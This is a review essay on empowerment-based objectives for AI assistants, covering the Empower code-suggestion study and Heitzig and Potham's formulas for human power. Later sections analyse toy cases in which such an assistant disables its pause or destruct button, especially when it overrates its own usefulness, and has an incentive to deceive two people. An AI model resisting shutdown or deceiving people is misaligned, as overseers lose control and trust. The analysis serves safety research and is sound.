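| 0.32 bits | After 4 routine tokens | After 4 routine tokens |
| 1 bit | Just before the decision | 1 token after the decision |
| 4 bits | 17 tokens after the decision | 41 tokens after the decision |

The scorer's error changes who makes the decision only when the threshold is 1 bit. The researchers used 0.32 bits in their simulations and 4 bits in their study with people. Even with a perfect scorer, the assistant would learn to choose among four equally popular options at 4 bits, and would stop partway through the routine code at 0.32 bits.

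### How good the probabilities are

If a scorer is well calibrated, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.9, for example, are right about 90% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how well calibrated Empower's scorers are on code written by people, but there is related evidence.

Proskurina and colleagues tested three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose instruction-tuned version was both assistant and scorer in Empower's study with people. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the average gap between Llama's probabilities and its accuracy grew from 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points after instruction tuning. The gap grew for all three models on all three tests, and for one model it went from 1.2 to 22.3 points. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than the originals, and identifies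 the later stages of training as the cause. A simple test of Empower would be to use the original model as the scorer, but the Empower paper reports no comparison of scorers.

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder attempt 1,775 programming problems. When a program failed its tests, they looked for the smallest change that would make it pass, then checked how well the model's probabilities predicted which lines had to change. They measured this with the Brier skill score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every line the average rate at which lines needed changing.

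The overall scores were −0.34 for GPT-4o and −1.18 for Qwen2.5-Coder, so the unadjusted probabilities were worse than useless. For functions taken from real GitHub projects, the scores were −1.20 and −2.11. Rescaling the probabilities to fit the data raised the overall scores only to 0.03 and 0.01. The probabilities therefore contained little information about which lines were wrong, so correcting general overconfidence would not be enough.

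These results may make Empower look worse than it is. The two models were scoring their own code, and a model that writes the tokens it rates most probable tends to pick ones whose probability it overestimates, much as in the optimizer's curse. Empower's scorer rates programs that another model wrote. Gros and Devanbu also count a line as right if the program passes its tests, whether or not a particular programmer would have written it.

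A small extra model trained to predict which lines would need changes got better results. It scored 0.17 for GPT-4o's code and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-Coder's. But it never scored above 0.08 on the GitHub functions when it had been trained only on other kinds of problems. A designer who wanted better predictions would probably need training examples from the kind of code the assistant will work on.

A threshold that suits one programming language may not suit another. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured the surprise of 18 models on 2,254 GitHub files in 14 languages. For every model, surprise was highest on Shell, a language for automating tasks on a computer, and Java was among the three languages with the lowest surprise. If surprise averaged 0.5 bits per token in one language and 1 bit in another, a threshold of 4 bits would allow about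 eight tokens in the first and four in the second.

Writing less Shell would be right if people write Shell in more varied ways, but a mistake if the models have just learned it less well. The average surprise doesn't distinguish these cases. Kotti and colleagues found no significant link between a language's surprise and its share of one model's training data, but 14 languages are too few to rule one out. The absolute surprise values also differed between models, so a designer who changed the scorer would have to choose η again.

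### Simulated programmers

The researchers first tested Empower with two larger language models, Gemma-3-27B-it and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as simulated programmers. In each round, the assistant suggests code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then writes up to ten tokens. The test set was 554 competitive programming problems. For each simulated programmer, the researchers trained the assistant on solutions written by the same model.

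The table gives the share of problems solved and suggestions accepted when the assistant is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: solved, accepted | Llama as programmer: solved, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Empower (η = 0.32) | 17.6%, 67.0% | 28.2%, 31.7% |
| Untrained | 6.4%, 38.3% | 17.0%, 29.7% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4%, 64.9% | 15.6%, 53.7% |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 6.2%, 26.8% | 10.4%, 25.7% |
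| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 7.0%, 23.1% | 9.7%, 16.5% |

The last two assistants were trained on the same programs as Empower, but on continuations of a fixed length. Their poor results are good evidence that choosing where to stop matters. Empower also solved the most problems with two other assistant models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Its smallest lead was 21.8% against 19.8% for an untrained assistant, which is within the margin of error.

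The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length continuations. The full results don't seem to support a number that high. With Gemma as the programmer, the average improvement over training on the next 20 tokens is about 117%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

The simulated programmer never worked without an assistant, so the results don't show whether any of these assistants was better than none. They also can't show whether the assistant took decisions away from the programmer. The only goal was to pass the tests, so the programmer lost nothing if the assistant chose a different but equally correct algorithm.

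### Eighteen people

In the user study, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player on a grid with lava squares. They worked without help for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The assistants were Empower with η = 4 and Base-20, which was the same model without the training and with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. The researchers chose these two because pilot participants tended to prefer them.

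| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher (p = 0.0002), it made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants deleted 26% fewer characters after accepting one (p = 0.012). The reported p-value for the preference for Empower, 0.015, corresponds to a one-sided test on 14 of 18 people. A two-sided test gives 0.031, which is still significant. Participants also chose Empower as the more relevant assistant 61% of the time, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

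*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* says on its project page that Base-20's suggestions often made wrong assumptions about what the user intended. That fits the idea that people prefer Empower because it stops before decisions. But Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and less frequent, and people may simply prefer fewer interruptions. Comparing Empower with an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions would separate the two explanations.

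People deleted fewer characters from Empower's suggestions, but this could be because the suggestions were shorter, not because they were better. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, people deleted about 22% of what they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from Base-20. This comparison is rough, because accepted suggestions may have been shorter than average.

The paper gives no results for different values of the threshold η in the same setting, so it is unknown how much the choice matters or whether a threshold of 4 bits lets the assistant make decisions for people. The researchers acknowledge that code outside programming contests may need a more robust scorer.

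### Whether approval reveals the errors

Checking whether programmers accept the suggestions could miss a bad scorer, because an assistant can have more of its suggestions accepted and still help less. In the simulations with Llama as the programmer, Llama accepted 53.7% of the suggestions from the untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens and 31.7% of those from Empower. But it solved only 15.6% of the problems with the untrained assistant, compared with 28.2% with Empower.

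Acceptance also doesn't show whether the programmer would have written the suggestion themselves or was only willing to keep it. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example always suggests the same one of the four ways of storing data. A quarter of programmers wanted it anyway, and half of the others accept it because it works. The acceptance rate is a seemingly excellent 62.5%, but three in five of those who accepted would have chosen something else. If these programs later became training data, the suggested option would appear in 62.5% of them instead of 25%, and higher confidence in it from a new scorer would be justified.

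The simulated programmers were even less likely to object, because they were told to reject a suggestion only if it was wrong, introduced a bug or otherwise set them back. With real people, acceptance depends partly on habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) finds that developers and projects that have accepted more suggestions in the past are more likely to accept new ones. In the study with 18 people, each person tried both assistants, which largely removes the effect of these differences from the comparison.

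People may even prefer an assistant that takes over. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with the chatbot Claude that users had rated. It counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. This differs from the mutual information that Empower uses, but it covers the case where someone hands a decision to an assistant. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

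Ratings were below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had actually acted against their own values. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Ratings therefore seem to reflect the harms that people notice. A programmer will delete the assistant's code if they see that it stores data the wrong way, but will keep it if they never think about the alternatives.

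This evidence doesn't apply directly to code. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than 1% of those about software development had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a different answer.

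Acceptance doesn't help detect the opposite error, withholding a useful suggestion, because a programmer can't reject a suggestion that never appears. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and the ones it withheld could include both decisions it rightly left to the programmer and logging calls it should have written.

A better check would be to withhold suggestions at random and compare what people write with and without them. If the assistant writes only what the programmer would have written anyway, each way of storing data should appear about as often with suggestions as without. A shift towards the one the assistant usually suggests would mean that the assistant was making the decision for programmers. The programs written without suggestions would also reveal the logging call, which people type the same way every time but the assistant never offers.

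## A planned objective for many people: explicit models of human behaviour

Empower has to predict one programmer's next few tokens. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an assistant that predicts how everyone around it would act under every goal they might have. From these predictions, the assistant estimates how many goals each person could attain, and it favours actions that raise a combined score for everyone. It does not estimate which goal anyone actually has. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, posted by the same researchers in August 2026, develops the mathematics further and is the source of the main formulas below.

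The assistant plans with two explicit models. The world model contains the possible states, the actions open to everyone in each state, and the dynamics. The behaviour model gives the probability that a person will take each action, given the state and a goal. Ordinary empowerment needs only the world model, so this proposal adds a second possible source of error.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

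A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. "Be in the kitchen", for example, is the set of all states with the person in the kitchen. The person's capability to attain g from state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ_h · E[C(s′, g)],

with C = 0 if everything ends before the person attains g. The average E runs over the next states s′ that the two models predict when the person pursues g. Other people's behaviour enters as an average over their possible goals, and the assistant's own policy enters too. With the discount factor γ_h slightly below 1, C is a discounted probability of success.

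A person's individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, a person who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, so the person has 1 bit. A model that gets the success rate wrong by a factor of two is therefore wrong by 2 bits.

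*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that seven requirements determine this formula for I, except for the value of ζ. One requirement is that power should add up across unrelated parts of life, and another is that adding an unattainable goal should change nothing. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric: a person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has log₂ k bits, and one who has no control over a random choice among them has −log₂ k. The formula for C has weaker support because its requirements allow many formulas, from which Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

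### What channel capacity leaves out

For a single decision, with ζ = 1, a perfectly rational person and one goal for each outcome, I is never lower than ordinary empowerment. The two measures diverge when people make mistakes, because empowerment depends on what a person could achieve with the best use of their actions, while I depends on what they would achieve.

The keypad door shows why that matters. A person who doesn't know the code and has one guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching any given room of the six behind the door. Their power is therefore about 1 bit, almost all of it from the two rooms they can already reach. Once they know the code, they can reach all eight rooms, and their power is 3 bits. An assistant that maximizes I therefore has a reason to tell them the code, unlike one that maximizes empowerment.

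This depends on a behaviour model that includes what people know. If the model assumes that everyone knows the code, there is again no reason to tell them.

Some errors that were harmless under empowerment are harmful under the new measure. Swapping the two buttons in the model, each of which works nine times in ten, left empowerment unchanged. But suppose a behaviour model built from records of what people press correctly predicts that someone who wants the left door presses "left". Combined with the swapped dynamics, it predicts that people get the door they want only one time in ten. Counting just the two doors as goals, the estimate is log₂(2 × 0.01) = −5.6 bits, although the true value is log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.7 bits. An assistant with these two models might well remove the panel.

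### A formula for imperfect people

The 2025 version spells out a behaviour model. With probability ν the person follows habit, and otherwise they lean towards actions that seem better to them:

π(a | s, g) = ν π⁰(a | s, g) + (1 − ν) exp(β_h Q(s, g, a)) / Σ exp(β_h Q(s, g, a′)).

Here π⁰ is the habitual policy, which can include social norms, and β_h measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Q is how well the person expects an action to serve the goal, based on what they believe other people will do. Reddy and colleagues inferred one pilot's mistaken beliefs from practice flights, but here the designer has to supply such beliefs for everybody.

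Heitzig and Potham deliberately make one part of Q unrealistic by assuming that the person expects the assistant to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. This gives the assistant a reason to commit itself, for example by labelling its buttons and binding itself to the labels. In their example, a person wants the assistant to do either task A or task B. With ζ = 2 and a rational person, labelled buttons give 1 bit, and doing A without asking gives 0 bits. Waiting for a press on an unlabelled button gives −1 bit, because the model assumes that the person can only guess.

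The false assumption works well as long as the assistant can make commitments. If it can't, it will do A without waiting to be asked, even when the person has used the buttons for years and knows exactly what they do.

The value of β_h also matters a great deal. An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas this one stops adding options when the extra confusion costs more than they are worth. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is

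k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For people who err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, the 2025 paper suggests a β_h between about 3 and 7. With ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options when β_h is 3 and about 1,096 when it is 7. If the assistant assumes 7 and the truth is 3, it offers 1,096 options and expects the person to have 8.1 bits. The person has −1.5 bits instead, compared with 2.4 from the shorter menu. The opposite mistake loses just as much, about 3.9 bits, because someone who could handle 1,096 options gets 19.

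For uncertain cases, Heitzig and Potham suggest averaging the person's capability over the plausible values of β_h, but that doesn't solve the problem here. If 3 and 7 are equally likely, the average is highest with a menu of about 1,000 options, which is useless to half the people. Averaging 2^(−I) instead, which penalizes low power heavily, gives 28 options. A person with β_h = 3 would then have 2.35 bits and one with β_h = 7 would have 4.74. The size of the menu therefore depends on where in the calculation the designer averages over β_h.

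### Whose power counts most

The assistant combines everyone's individual power into one number:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where the sum runs over people h, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the assistant dislikes inequality. Unlike the plain sum that Yang and colleagues tried, this score limits trade-offs between people. With ξ = 1, taking someone's last bit is so costly that no gain for one other person who also starts at 1 bit could make up for it. With ξ = 2, no gain for three such people could.

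This protection depends on knowing who has little power. P weights a small change in someone's power in proportion to 2^(−ξ I_h). If ξ = 1 and two people both have 3 bits of power, each should get half the weight. But if the model's success rate for one of them, Ana, is wrongly set to only one half, her estimated power is 1 bit and her share of the weight becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%.

The distortion is even larger for big changes. Suppose the assistant can raise either Ana's power by half a bit or the other person's by some amount, and it estimates both gains accurately. It will choose Ana however much the other person would gain, because in the model even unlimited power for them can't make up for leaving Ana at 1 bit. But helping the other person would actually be better whenever they would gain more than half a bit.

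Overestimating the power of someone who has little hides their need. Suppose the wheelchair user can actually reach two rooms, but in the model they can walk and reach eight. A colleague can reach eight both in the model and in reality. The assistant can open two more rooms to the wheelchair user or three more to the colleague. If both people are certain to reach their rooms and ξ = 1, the better act leaves the smaller sum of 1/(number of rooms) over the two people.

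| Act | Sum in the model | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two more rooms for the wheelchair user | 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.225 | 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 |
| Three more rooms for the colleague | 1/8 + 1/11 = 0.216 | 1/2 + 1/11 = 0.591 |

The assistant helps the colleague, and P ends up 0.66 bits lower than it could have been. This model gives the wheelchair user 50% of the weight at the start, but an accurate model would have given them 80%.

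An error that affects everyone equally does much less damage. If the model halves every person's capabilities in every state, all the scores fall by the same amount and the assistant's choices stay the same. Heitzig and Potham deliberately designed the objective this way. The dangerous errors affect some people more than others, for example when a behaviour model fits most people but not those with a disability.

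### Looking ahead and choosing softly

The last two formulas extend the score over time and turn it into a policy:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ],

π_r(a | s) ∝ (E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−β_r).

The sum runs over all moments u from the present, t, onwards, and γ_r is the assistant's discount factor. Larger values of η (eta) give more weight to moments when people have little power, and larger values of ρ (rho) give more weight to unlucky futures. In the second formula, s′ is the state that follows the assistant's act a, and β_r sets how strictly the assistant prefers the best-scoring acts.

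L is very sensitive to small probabilities of disaster. Suppose there is one person, ξ = η = ρ = 1, and only the next moment counts. A safe act that leaves the person with 3 bits scores 3. A risky act with a 90% chance of leaving them with 4 bits and a 10% chance of leaving them with 0 scores 2.68, so the assistant prefers the safe act. If its model misses the risk, the assistant scores the risky act at 4 and prefers it. An assistant can also reject a harmless act that would have given the person 4 bits if it wrongly believes the act has a 6.7% chance of leaving them with 0.

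Heitzig and Potham consider a more extreme case, a pill that would put the person in a permanent coma. With their example values, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Withholding such a pill seems right, but no behaviour model is likely to be accurate to one in a million. For less obvious dangers, such as a sharp kitchen knife, the decision could depend on whatever probability the model assigns to acts that almost never appear in its data.

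Soft maximization is the proposal's most direct protection against errors of this kind. The assistant takes higher-scoring acts more often, but does not always take the highest-scoring one. The researchers argue that an act can look empowering because the model is wrong or because the formula misses some aspect of power, and that an assistant that fully maximized the score would seek out exactly those acts. Soft maximization also leads the assistant to explore a little, which can improve the model.

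The protection works best against small errors. An act that scores d bits higher than its rival is 2^(β_r d) times as likely to be chosen. With β_r = 5, errors of up to 0.1 bits in each score can change these odds by at most a factor of two. But if a wrong model scores clearing the stairs 1 bit higher than opening the side door, the assistant still clears the stairs 97% of the time.

A soft policy can also lead to worse choices when the model is right. If one act scores 3 bits and a hundred others score 2 bits each, the assistant picks one of the worse acts 76% of the time. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a soft policy is also dangerous because it gives every available act some probability, including flipping a switch that destroys the world. It suggests that the assistant could plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but actually choose more strictly.

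### Safeguards that use the same models

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also derives incentives for the assistant to communicate and to accept correction. In one toy situation, a person gives the wrong command, or the wrong answer to a request for confirmation, with probability 10%. With γ_h = 0.99, the assistant asks for confirmation once before acting, which raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have no incentive to ask.

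By the same formula, if the assistant wrongly believes that the person errs only 1% of the time, it doesn't ask, and the capability stays at 0.89. The more the assistant overestimates the person's accuracy, the less likely it is to ask the question that would reveal a mistake.

Letting people switch the assistant off has the same weakness. In another toy situation, the person can attain effectively 100 goals with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant keeps its pause button working as long as the probability that the person presses it is below about 9% at each step. It usually disables a second button that would destroy it. If the assistant overestimates its own usefulness and thinks the person could attain only 70 goals alone, the limit falls to 2.4%, so it disables the pause button for a person who would press it 5% of the time. The assistant is therefore more likely to disable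 the button when it exaggerates how much it helps, which is when people would most want to pause it.

The incentive to communicate can also be an incentive to deceive. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one defects, that person succeeds for certain and the other has a 1/3 chance. When their beliefs about each other are correct, one defects and the other cooperates. But if each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, because cooperating is the better reply to a defector. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P rises from −3.3 to −1.8, so the assistant has a reason to deceive both of them. The paper suggests penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts.

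The support for these claims varies considerably:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The formula for individual power follows from the seven requirements | Proof |
| The assistant limits menus, asks for confirmation and makes commitments | Proofs for toy situations, with a correct model |
| It usually allows people to pause it but not to destroy it | Derivation for one toy situation, with approximations and numerical results |
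| It follows social norms and usually divides resources equally | Worked examples |
| It teaches skills and provides useful information | Intuition |
| Updating the models and choosing softly limit the harm from errors | Argument only |

### One key and one locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld with one assistant and one simulated person. A locked door separated the person from their goal, and only the assistant could fetch the key. Every open cell counted as a possible goal. The assistant first learned a behaviour model for each goal by trial and error, then learned its own policy from the power score, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the way.

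Stepping aside is a good sign, because an assistant that opened the door and stood in the doorway wouldn't have helped. But the experiment didn't compare this assistant with one that maximized ordinary empowerment, which would presumably have opened the door too. It also involved only one person, so it couldn't test fairness. The simulated person apparently behaved as the learned model predicted, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people behave differently.

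The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on estimating the scores at larger scale and testing the approach. A related study co-authored by Heitzig has since appeared. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) had five language models turn written descriptions of situations into formal world models, since nobody could write one by hand for every new situation.

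For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 generated models ran without formal errors, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The usual fault was extra structure. In a bidding game, one language model added bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out, and its world model had 101 states, while the reference model was compact. Repeating the same request often gave a different world model.

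Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how these differences affect planning or empowerment, but some effects follow from the formulas. From the same description of a seating dispute at a corporate dinner in Riyadh, one language model produced five possible end states and another produced two. If each end state is a goal that a person can attain with certainty, that person has 2.32 bits of empowerment in the first world model and 1 bit in the second.

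Some of the mismatches are reasonable differences in detail rather than mistakes, but they can still cause harm, because splitting one outcome into several adds goals to the sum. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* discusses this problem and the option of making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. But then the level of detail in the world model determines the list.

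In the more open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left out things the researchers expected. Leaving out a person is especially serious for a fair objective. Someone who isn't in the model adds nothing to the sum in P, and neither does someone with unlimited power, so the assistant treats a person it has overlooked as if they needed no help.

### General knowledge about people

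One objection is that the behaviour model may be as hard to learn as the goals it is meant to replace. To learn how people act when they want something, an assistant needs examples in which it knows what they wanted. The model also has to be right for goals that people rarely pursue, since the sum includes those too. Heitzig and Potham's assistant doesn't have to infer which goal a person has now, but it still needs a behaviour model, as goal inference does.

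They reply that general statistical knowledge should be enough. Language models have already learned a lot about what people want and which norms they follow, so the assistant wouldn't need data about any particular person's goals. This is reasonable for deciding which goals to put on the list, but less convincing for estimating how well a particular person could attain them.

Suppose 99% of the people in a building can climb stairs, and the assistant applies that figure to everyone. For the wheelchair user it calculates log₂(2 + 6 × 0.99²) = 2.98 bits, when the true value is 1 bit. An average that is accurate for the building therefore produces a large error for the person whom the fair objective is supposed to protect most. The assistant could see the wheelchair and use a different figure, but it can't see poor eyesight, a fear of lifts or an inability to read the signs.

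The proposal feeds observations back into both models, which should correct such errors over time, but this is harder because the assistant doesn't guess the person's goals. If the person never goes upstairs, a behaviour model conditional on goals can't distinguish inability from lack of interest without some belief about what the person wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions a middle course, in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and weights the sum accordingly. That would help it distinguish inability from lack of interest, but if it wrongly concluded that the person had no interest in the upper floor, it would also stop counting lost access to the rooms there as a loss.
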